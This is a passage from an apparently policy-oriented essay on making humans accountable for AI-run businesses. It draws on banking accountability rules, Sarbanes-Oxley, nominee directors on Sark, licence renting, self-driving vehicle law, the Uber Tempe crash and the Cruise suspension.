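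This is manageable for one order but not for 20,000 actions a day. The PRA says it takes a firm's size and complexity into account, so reasonable steps for the founder would mostly be decisions about the system, such as making the agent wait for her approval before it pays a new supplier. She would then really be directing the business. But Abarca had a department, a board and a regulator that spent years reconstructing what he had read, and a small online retailer has none of these. Its agent can also produce confident letters of assurance faster than SABIS could.

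### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government now wants a lighter regime. The Treasury, the PRA and the FCA all published proposals in July 2025. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread desire to streamline the regime without undermining its benefits. According to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the government and the regulators both aim to cut the burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust.

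The regulators began with the changes that did not need legislation, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, references, statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps. It also covers the rule that lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager for up to 12 weeks without approval. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA expected to consult on a second phase later in the year.

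The larger changes need Parliament's approval. In 2025 HM Treasury proposed removing the certification of less senior staff from legislation and reforming the system of prior approval for senior managers. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) confirms that the Treasury also wants regulators to decide applications faster. A new two-month deadline would change little, because the FCA (2026) says it already decides 94.7% of applications within that time and that the PRA decides 98%.

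*Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), by the campaign group Transparency Task Force, argues that regulators cannot reduce vetting, relax reporting and drop certification roles while claiming that accountability remains intact. It says some might call this "regulatory theatre". The criticism is too sweeping, since a short form can identify the responsible person as well as a long one, and accountability comes mainly from the duty to take reasonable steps. The effect of prior approval is harder to judge, because the PRA had never formally refused anyone, but the prospect of its scrutiny may have kept unsuitable candidates from applying.

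Unlike the hours firms spend on paperwork, the bank failures that careful managers prevented cannot be counted. No one measured the regime's benefits against a comparison group, so the government cannot know how much it would lose by halving the burden.

### Executives who certify accounts

American law imposes a narrower duty with much harsher penalties. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for controls that should bring important information to their attention, so they cannot simply choose to stay uninformed. Someone who knowingly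 certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Scrushy's certificate proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but the prosecution still had to prove that he knew they were false. All five of HealthSouth's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy said that they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 counts.

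Having to sign did affect Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs. He testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts in 2002. He eventually signed, and later pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. Scrushy lost in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a lawsuit on behalf of HealthSouth's shareholders.

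The Scrushy and Abarca cases show opposite weaknesses. Sarbanes-Oxley allows prison sentences, but prosecutors must prove what an executive knew, which is difficult when subordinates handled the details and would be more difficult if software had. Abarca's regulator had to show only that he had been careless, but it fined him only a few weeks' pay when its penalty policy allowed more. A regulator with the PRA's powers could punish carelessness with heavier fines or bans, without the threat of prison.

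Studies of certification have mixed results. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of nearly a thousand large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts, which let researchers compare companies that met the deadline with those that did not. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the stock market barely reacted. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the shares of large banks rose when their executives certified. Outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to assess, so they may learn more from a signature. But share prices show whether investors learned something, not whether executives became more careful.

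Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) looked at conduct more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Companies can make their profits look better through accounting estimates, or through real decisions such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation through estimates grew until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through real decisions rose. The scandals and other parts of the Act may have contributed, and there was no comparison group of similar companies outside the law. Still, the pattern suggests that executives became more careful about what they had to sign for and moved some of the manipulation elsewhere. If the charger company's founder had to certify every payment above $5,000, she might watch those payments closely and neglect the product descriptions.

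### Assigned responsibility and symbolic structures

Some of the best evidence that assigning responsibility changes results comes from a different field, workplace diversity. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, asked which corporate programmes increased the share of women and Black people in management. They followed 708 American private-sector workplaces from 1971 to 2002, combining annual staffing reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted each programme. They could therefore compare workplaces before and after they adopted a programme with workplaces that had not adopted it.

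Diversity training, which tries to change managers' attitudes, did little. After it began, the odds that a manager was a Black woman fell by about 7%. Making somebody responsible for diversity worked much better. In workplaces that set up a committee to oversee it, those odds rose by about 27%, the odds for white women by 19%, and the odds for Black men by 12%. Appointing full-time diversity staff also helped all three groups. Training and mentoring programmes worked better where someone was responsible for the results.

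These are changes in odds, so they can be small in absolute terms. If 2% of a company's managers were Black women, a 27% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.5%. The companies also chose their own programmes, and one that appoints a committee may be more committed in ways the data do not measure. "Responsibility" here meant setting goals and monitoring progress, and nobody on the committee faced a fine.

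Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gives a more sceptical account of the same kind of structure in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination by employers but did little to define compliance, and enforcement was weak. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which made them look compliant while leaving managers much of their freedom. In later work, Edelman and several colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. These findings are much what Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremony would predict.

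The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Edelman's 1992 study explains why organisations create these offices, while Kalev and her co-authors measured what happened afterwards. A diversity officer appointed for show may still take the job seriously. Edelman and Petterson (1999), in *Symbols and Substance in Organizational Response to Civil Rights Law*, found that equal-opportunity offices did not by themselves improve the position of women and minorities. But employers with such offices ran more recruitment programmes aimed at these groups, and those programmes did help.

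Whether making someone responsible works probably depends on whether anyone can see the result and has a reason to look. A company can count its managers every year, and federal contractors had to show their figures to a government agency that could review them. Kalev and her co-authors found that some programmes worked better at these contractors. "Reasonable steps" is as vague as the civil rights law that Edelman studied, and its result, the absence of a disaster, is invisible in most years, so a senior manager has good reason to concentrate on her paperwork. The 972 pages given to TSB's board contained a great deal about readiness but not the letter that showed how little SABIS had promised.

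The PRA looked beyond the paperwork, which Edelman's judges might have accepted as proof of good management, but only after 1.9 million customers had suffered. A regulator of AI-run businesses could test whether earlier checks help by requiring every such business to name a responsible manager, then using planted faults to inspect a randomly chosen half of the businesses during the first two years. If the uninspected businesses kept just as much paperwork but had more accidents, the inspections would be preventing accidents that naming a manager alone did not.

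## Nominee directors and professionals who lend their licences

Britain's financial regulators vet a bank's senior managers before they start work, but most company directors face no such vetting. This means a business that needs a human on its board can pay someone to lend their name. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a small Channel Island, served as paid nominee directors of thousands of companies.

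### The directors of Sark

Owners hired islanders as directors mainly for secrecy and tax. The public record showed the islander's name, and the owner could claim that the company was managed outside any high-tax country. Andrew Edwards, a former Treasury official, examined the practice in his 1998 review of the islands' financial regulation for the British government. According to the Irish Times' *Report urges Channel Islands to tighten rules*, he found that Sark's 575 residents held about 15,000 directorships, and that three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each.

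The best-known of these directors was Philip Croshaw. By January 1999 he had 3,378 companies, which paid between £50 and £400 each for his name, according to *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999). If he had worked 2,000 hours a year, he could have given each company about 35 minutes a year. One fee from each company would have brought in between £170,000 and £1.35 million.

One of Croshaw's companies, a car-hire firm called Oldham Vehicle Contracts, collapsed owing £570,000. The Irish Times reported that the trade department alleged Croshaw had been a front for the firm's real director, who had been disqualified. If so, his signature let a banned director run a company, as well as hiding an owner from the tax authorities.

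The High Court in Manchester banned Croshaw from British directorships in January 1999, in *Official Receiver v Vass*. He offered no defence. Britain set no limit on directorships, so he had broken no law by accepting more than 3,000, and the court had to object to how he had carried them out. Mr Justice Blackburne said that the office of director carries responsibilities and that he would not tolerate someone who took on so many companies and then "totally abrogates responsibility", according to ICIJ's *'Fatal Blow' Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*. On this reasoning, the number of posts is evidence that a director cannot be doing the job, but neglecting one company could be enough for a ban.

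Courts have since said that directors have a continuing duty to know enough about the company's business to do their work, which the judgment in *ES Manufacturing Ltd, Re* restates. Like senior managers at banks, directors may delegate work but must supervise it, so the charger company's founder would have to supervise her agent even without a financial regulator.

Before the Croshaw case ended, the chairman of Sark's association of company administrators told The Irish Times that tighter rules in Ireland would move the business to another jurisdiction. His prediction was better than that of a British minister, who called the ruling a "fatal blow" to the trade. Guernsey Press' *Half-brother of Olympic gold medallist accused of being 'sham director'* (2012) reports the claim that islanders carried on abroad after Guernsey and its neighbours legislated against the practice. ICIJ, a network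 of investigative journalists, traced them to Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Nevis and Vanuatu. The South China Morning Post reported that the journalists identified more than 21,500 companies that used 28 nominees, or about 770 companies per nominee.

A lawyer for one former Sark resident replied that his client was a genuine director, who could refuse to sign documents, change the instructions to the bank, or resign. Those are real powers, and many honest directors have few others. But a director with several hundred companies would rarely learn of a reason to use them.

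### What a nominee earns and loses

In a recent British case, a firm called Atherton advertised itself as a corporate rescue service and took over failing companies so that their directors could walk away from the debts. The departing directors paid Atherton between £5,000 and £20,000, according to the Insolvency Service's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties at companies*. Atherton then installed a new director, often Neville Taylor.

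The Insolvency Service's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* reports that Atherton paid Taylor £266,914 to become the sole director of more than 400 companies. That is less than £670 a company, so most of the money stayed with the people who arranged the scheme. At 12 of the companies, more than £7.6 million in assets had gone missing by the time of liquidation, and Taylor had made little or no attempt to secure the assets or records.

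Taylor accepted a nine-year ban from January 2025. He had earned the equivalent of nearly £30,000 for each year of the ban. A ban is a heavy penalty for somebody who wants to run companies, but it is a much lighter one for somebody whose only business is lending their name, because they lose little besides the chance to keep doing so.

Directors can also have to pay creditors, even if they never wanted the post. In 2018 Miranda Smith, a county council employee, became the sole director of a furniture company for three months because her partner, who went on running it, pressed her to. In *Stacks Living Limited & Ors v Balvinder Shergill & Anor* (2025), the High Court accepted that she was an honest witness and knew practically nothing about the company. It held her liable anyway, because every director has an "irreducible duty" to find out something about the business, and the most basic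 enquiry would have shown her that the company could not pay its local taxes.

Smith had to cover the increase in the company's deficit while she was in charge, starting two weeks after her appointment. She also had to repay the company for the improper payments made in that time. Irwin Mitchell's *The implications for directors' duties of the High Court's decision* (2025) explains that the judge considered reducing the first sum because of how she came to be appointed, but decided that this would be unprincipled. Her ignorance could not excuse her because it was part of the wrong.

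This rule is much stricter than the Sark directors seem to have expected, but it is enforced only if somebody sues. Smith's case reached court because the company became insolvent and its liquidators thought the claims worth pursuing. The charger company's customers might benefit in the same way if a liquidator sued its director and the director had money.

### Checking that a director exists

Until recently, Companies House, which keeps Britain's register of companies, accepted the directors' names that applicants gave it without checking that the people were real. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, new directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, usually by matching their face to a passport or other photo document. Existing directors had to do so when their company next filed its annual confirmation statement, which spread the work over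 12 months. The rule also covers people who control a company, for example by owning more than a quarter of it. Companies House expected six to seven million people to need the check during those 12 months.

The checks should stop people from registering invented directors or using a stranger's name. They would also make it harder for an AI agent to form a company with a fabricated passport, a danger that Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network describes in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025).

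But Taylor would have passed an identity check. He was a real person, and investigators knew his name, address and date of birth. The check takes place once, before the director has done anything, and does not cover the company. Croshaw could have completed it during one of his 35-minute appointments and used the result for all his other companies.

The system could still help to find people like them. Each verified person receives a code that connects their posts, so Companies House could list everyone with more than 100 directorships and ask them what a few of their companies sell and who can move the money. A nominee who could not answer would be easy to recognise. But the identity rules do not require anyone to ask, and Companies House, as a British register, cannot count posts in Nevis.

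### Builders who rent out a licence

One reason to require a licensed professional is that they have more to lose than the average Sark resident. In California, a building company can get a contractor's licence through a responsible managing officer, someone with the necessary experience who has normally passed the state's exams. State law makes the officer responsible for directly supervising and controlling the company's construction work.

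Some officers take a fee and never visit a site. Builders call this renting a licence, and California's Contractors State License Board treats it as an abuse. The board's regulations define supervision as managing the work through technical and administrative decisions, checking its quality, or overseeing it on site. Any one of these can be enough, so an officer need not be at the site every day but must do more than sign the application.

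In California, an individual can qualify more than one company only in certain circumstances, such as owning at least 20% of each, and can never act for more than three in a year. An officer who breaks these rules can face up to six months in jail and a fine of $3,000 to $5,000.

The company may have much more at stake. A contractor in California who works without a proper licence cannot sue for payment, and the customer can demand back everything already paid. Courts have let customers argue that a company whose officer was a sham did not have a proper licence. A customer in a dispute over a $400,000 job therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the officer ever supervised it, while few regulators would have the resources to investigate each job so closely.

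### Doctors who own a practice on paper

Many American states require doctors to own all or most of a medical practice, to keep commercial owners from influencing treatment. Investors often get around this by using two companies. A doctor owns the practice, and the investors own a management company that supplies the offices, the billing and much of the staff for a large fee. The doctor may also sign an agreement that lets the management company transfer the doctor's shares to another doctor for a token price.

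A doctor in this position owns the practice in name but can lose it by disagreeing with the manager. The human director of a Delaware corporation would be just as weak if Bayern's software controlled the shares.

Medical regulators have long argued that business decisions can also be medical decisions. Under the Medical Board of California's guidance, only doctors may choose medical equipment, make decisions about billing codes, or hire and fire clinical staff on grounds of competence. But a rule about who should decide is hard to enforce when a contract lets someone else replace that person.

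Oregon tried to deal with this in 2025 with SB 951. The state already required doctors to hold a majority of a practice's shares. With some exceptions, the new law stops a management company, and the people who own or work for it, from holding a majority stake in a practice it manages or serving as the practice's directors or officers. It also restricts agreements that control who can buy the doctor's shares, but still allows them in cases such as the doctor losing their medical licence.

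The law also forbids the management company from exercising "de facto control" over the practice in ways that affect care. Its examples include setting clinicians' schedules, deciding how many clinical staff to employ, and setting prices and billing policies. An investigator can therefore look beyond who owns the shares on paper and ask, for example, who decided that each doctor would see 30 patients a day.

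The new restrictions applied to new arrangements from January 2026, but existing ones have until January 2029 to comply, so there is little evidence yet about whether the law works. The law also cannot make a doctor want to overrule the manager, though it can protect one who does. An owner might keep all the powers it protects and still accept every recommendation without reading it.

Oregon's approach would suit AI-run businesses better than a rule about titles. The law could require that the accountable human be able to stop a payment and change the agent's instructions, and could forbid the agent's supplier from choosing or dismissing that person. Delaware's draft, by contrast, lets the member decide what powers its member representative has. Oregon's approach doesn't fit perfectly, because business owners normally need to be able to replace managers. The law could let owners keep that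 right but require them to report each dismissal and the reason for it, as a check on those who remove anyone who objects.

### The price of a name

Someone who cares only about money will lend their name if the fee is greater than the chance of a sanction multiplied by what the sanction would cost them. Suppose a sanction would cost them $200,000, mostly in future earnings. They would need a fee of more than $2,000 a year if the chance of a sanction is 1% a year, and more than $40,000 if it is 20%.

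The real chance may be well below 1%. LexisNexis' *Disqualification Newsletter* reported that British authorities disqualified about 100 directors a month in 2013. The register then held about three million companies, so there was one disqualification a year for every 2,500 companies, or 0.04%. At that rate, the price of a name would be $80. Nominees probably get into trouble more often than other directors, so this figure is too low for them, but it is close to the fees on Sark in order of magnitude.

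Holding many posts also lowers the expected cost of each one, because a nominee can lose their career only once. The table assumes that each company independently has a 1% or 20% chance of leading to a sanction, and that a single sanction costs the nominee $200,000 however many posts they hold.

| Posts held | Lowest fee per post at 1% | Lowest fee per post at 20% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
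| 3 | $1,980 | $32,530 |
| 20 | $1,820 | $9,880 |
| 100 | $1,270 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $200 |

Someone with 1,000 posts is almost certain to face a sanction within a year at either rate, so checking companies more often doesn't change the price. Limiting the number of posts raises it, and with California's limit of three, increasing the chance from 1% to 20% makes a name about 16 times more expensive. India's Companies Act allows 20 directorships, so its limit has a weaker effect. Enforcing a limit also requires counting posts across borders, since Croshaw's companies were in at least Britain, Ireland and the Isle of Man.

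The table leaves out the fees that a busy nominee would lose if banned, which can be large. Some directors of Cayman Islands investment funds held hundreds of posts worth up to $30,000 a year each, according to Tax Research UK, a blog relaying a report in the *Financial Times*. That income gives such a director a reason to avoid trouble that regulators would notice, but not necessarily to run the funds well.

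A required ownership stake adds to what the nominee can lose. If a business is worth $500,000 and the nominee must buy 20% of it with their own money, they have another $100,000 at risk. This raises the lowest fee they would accept by $1,000 if the chance of losing the stake is 1%, and by $20,000 if it is 20%. The requirement also makes it hard for one person to hold many posts, since 1,000 stakes of that size would cost $100 million. But the businesses that most need an accountable human may be worth very little. A fifth of the charger company's last $20,000 is only $4,000. The rule would also have to stop the business from lending the nominee the money, because a stake bought that way would put little of the nominee's own money at risk.

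Bans are less of a deterrent to the people most likely to volunteer. A retired person with no plans to run a company might value avoiding a ban at $5,000, and would accept $50 a year to serve as a nominee if the chance of a ban were 1%, or $1,000 if it were 20%. Argentina's promoters pose the same problem, since those who charge the least have the least to lose. Bans can also be short. LexisNexis (2013) describes a Scottish case in which a director who had abandoned all the duties of the post for 18 years received a two-year ban, the legal minimum. The main benefit of a ban is that it removes a nominee from every post at once, which in Taylor's case meant more than 400 companies.

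Making nominees expensive is not enough if a genuine overseer costs more. Suppose a capable person who directs the business would cost $100,000 a year, and a nominee facing a 20% chance of sanction would charge $40,000. The business could still save up to $60,000 by using the nominee. The chance of sanction would have to reach 50% before the two cost the same.

Penalising the business closes this gap more cheaply. If the business also has a 20% chance of having to repay its customers $400,000, as a Californian builder might, its expected cost rises by $80,000. This brings the total cost of using a nominee to $120,000, so a genuine overseer costs less. The penalty works only if the business has $400,000 to lose, so the law would also need to require minimum capital or insurance.

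### Nominees for AI-run businesses

AI agents could greatly increase the demand for people who lend their names as directors. An ordinary company usually has at least one human who runs it and can serve as its director. An AI-run business may have nobody suitable, and one owner could start hundreds of them. If a country had a million AI-run businesses and one person could properly direct three, it would need about 333,000 directors. If each person only lent their name, and did so for 1,000 businesses, 1,000 people would be enough. A strict limit on how many directorships one person may hold would therefore make many AI-run businesses unprofitable, and their owners would lobby hard against it. Some of those businesses would be harmless, which is a drawback of the limit.

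Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one human who is liable for it. That person would have to prove in person, at a police station or a bank for example, that they are human, and do so again whenever the company changes hands. A country could also require the person to live there. He recognises that an AI agent might hire a nominee remotely, but points out that at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally".

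To strengthen deterrence, Knobel suggests that a licensed professional confirm the human's presence, because professionals have something to lose. But the builders and doctors also had licences and careers to lose, and some lent their names anyway. The risk of losing a licence raises what professionals charge to lend their names, but may not raise it enough to deter buyers.

Even so, a nominee gives investigators a first person to question, which is a serious argument for requiring a name, however nominal. Without Croshaw's name on the register, officials could not have taken him to court over his part in the car-hire firm. Nominees may also give investigators information, especially if they earned £670 and face a claim for much more. Some people who take a post for the fee will read the papers once they understand that they can be liable.

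The argument depends on the nominee knowing something. Smith answered the court's questions honestly but had little to tell it, and Taylor's neglect made it harder for liquidators to find the missing assets. Piggott reports that lawmakers disliked nominees for making it so difficult to hold a company responsible. An investigator can waste months on the nominee, and outsiders trust the business more because it has a director.

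AI-run businesses would make this worse. At an ordinary company with a nominee, another human usually gives the orders, and investigators can look for that person through bank records and emails. In an AI-run business, the owner may have chosen a goal two years ago and the agent may have decided everything since, so the nominee could be the only person to question.

The law could make even a passive nominee more useful by requiring them to keep an up-to-date copy of the agent's records, a list of its accounts, and a way to switch it off. Regulators could check this by occasionally asking for the records within a day, and remove anyone who failed to produce them. At the charger company, such a nominee could have given investigators the factory's name the morning after the first fire and stopped the agent from ordering more chargers, though the first 10,000 would already have been sold.

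## Licensed operators of self-driving vehicles

A building company's licence in California depends on someone who has usually passed the state's exams. When software drives a taxi, there is no driver to examine, so lawmakers have had to choose who holds the licence and who answers for a crash. A driverless taxi company usually has many human managers, but software makes most of the decisions that could kill somebody.

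### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reports that Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the street outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

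1. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then kept changing its mind. Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases Uber had programmed a one-second delay, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control.
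3. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so if braking could only soften a crash.
4. Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

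Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

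Uber had done little about this problem. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside. The governor halted Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg died.

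Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). If the company's claim is right, better software would have saved her even with an inattentive operator.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

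### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame an automated system's failure on someone who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

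One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had also had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Elish argues that public accounts tend to focus on the pilots' mistakes and neglect the design that made those mistakes more likely.

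Vasquez fits this description only partly. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road, and she was breaking Uber's rule against using a phone. Prosecuting her was therefore reasonable. But only she faced a criminal charge, although Uber had chosen the delay in braking, removed the second operator and neglected to check the video.

She also had more control than many accountable humans at AI-run businesses would. If the charger company paid an employee to watch its agent, that employee would have the same dull job and might never see the factory order. If the law punished the employee for the fires, the founder could blame an inattentive worker and carry on as before. Unlike a nominee, who knowingly lends a name, someone in a moral crumple zone may sincerely try to do the job and still take the blame for a system that other people designed.

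### Who answers under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* mostly moves responsibility away from the person in the seat. Before a vehicle can legally count as self-driving, the government must authorise it for particular places and conditions. The vehicle has to be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act divides responsibility among four roles:

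| Role | Who can hold it | What they answer for | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company or a person | Ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally | The authorisation, and money in fines |
| Licensed operator | A company or a person | Detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody in charge | The licence, and money in fines |
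| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control | Taking over when the vehicle demands it, and duties such as paying tolls | The same as an ordinary driver |
| Nominated individual | A named person who has agreed to it | Safety information that the company gives the government | Up to five years in prison, or apparently 14 if someone dies or is seriously hurt |

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the government can fine the authorised entity, order it to change the software or suspend its authorisation. The user-in-charge loses this immunity if they ignore a demand to take over and the time allowed runs out. The car must give the person enough time to prepare, whereas Uber's design gave Vasquez one second. It must also deal safely with someone who fails to respond.

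But the immunity would not have protected her, because it applies only to authorised vehicles, and Uber's car could not have been authorised while it relied on somebody watching the road. Test drivers, who supervise the least reliable systems, therefore remain responsible as ordinary drivers.

The British Act also lets regulators act on what a car did without establishing the software's intent, a question Delaware's draft would settle by presumption. Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if a human driver who did the same thing would have committed an offence, assuming nothing could be proved about that driver's state of mind.

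### The person named for safety information

The nominated individual is the Act's closest equivalent to an accountable human. If a company gives the government false or misleading information that matters to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires, both the company and the nominated individual commit a crime. Not knowing that the information was wrong is no excuse. To avoid liability, the individual must prove that they "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to prevent the offence.

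In 2016, Parliament abandoned a similar reversal of the burden of proof for senior bankers. The reversal is easier to justify here because the duty is much narrower. A banker might have had to explain any breach in a large department, while the nominated individual answers for a defined set of information and must agree to the role.

The Act does not list what this person must know or do. To have a good chance of proving diligence, they would need to know which reports the company must submit, where the figures come from and who checks them. They would also need access to the underlying data and the authority to hold back a report that looked wrong. The Act guarantees neither, and a company could nominate a junior employee unless the detailed regulations prevent it.

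Other senior managers commit the offence only if they consent to it or connive in it, so an executive who never reads the safety reports is probably not liable. The Act makes a named person responsible for the company's honesty, but the company itself is responsible for the driving, and no individual is criminally liable merely because an authorised car drove badly.

This could work well for AI-run businesses. One person cannot review 20,000 actions a day, but they could check whether the company's report of last month's accidents is true.

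### What Britain has put into effect

Most of this does not yet apply. An official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the offence of giving false safety information as "prospective", meaning it has not taken effect. The Act allows regulations to require a nominated individual but does not itself require one, so the role will not exist unless ministers include it in the regulations.

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that ministers opened a consultation on a draft in June 2026, which runs until 9 September. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) had already asked for evidence on the rest of the system, but ministers had not published a response by late July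 2026. The target for full implementation is the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

The part covering driverless passenger services started early, and companies have been able to get permits for them in a pilot scheme since 15 May 2026. According to Mondaq, applicants must show that they are reputable, financially sound and competent, and submit plans for safety and managing incidents. The vehicle needs separate approvals, and the local transport authority must consent to any taxi-like service.

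London's first robotaxi service did not use the driverless permit. On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, began carrying paying passengers in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that this licensing requires a licensed driver to sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and to remain legally responsible for every journey, even while the software drives. At that point, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit.

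Those drivers do the job Vasquez did, but with paying passengers and presumably much better software, which makes it harder to stay attentive. The older licence ensures that a human is accountable for each journey, but that human could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

### California's permits and tickets for driverless cars

California has much more experience of driverless taxis. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. Companies must carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and must report collisions within ten days. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies can charge passengers. The permits belong to companies, and California has no counterpart to Britain's nominated individual.

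Until recently, the state also had no good way to handle ordinary traffic violations. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, applies from July 2026. It lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer for a traffic violation, and the manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV controls the manufacturer's permit, so a pattern of illegal turns could eventually threaten the whole business, even though the notice does not itself impose a fine. Emergency services can also tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, and the manufacturer must direct them away within two minutes.

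Britain's Act is stricter as written, since a single infraction can justify a fine or a suspension. California's approach seems sensible for minor offences, as long as the DMV acts when notices accumulate.

### The suspension of Cruise

The DMV had already used its strongest power against Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

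Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop and did not tell them about the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole recording but that connection problems may have interrupted it. The employees at the meeting never mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the meetings with regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive regulators.

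On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, followed by his co-founder Daniel Kan. In December the company dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer, and laid off about 900 other employees.

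Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. No individual appears to have faced criminal charges.

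The suspension did far more damage than the fines, though General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up. The executives resigned or the company removed them, and the law did not require any of them to leave. Still, a regulator that could only impose fines would probably not have produced the same result.

### What a licence adds to a name

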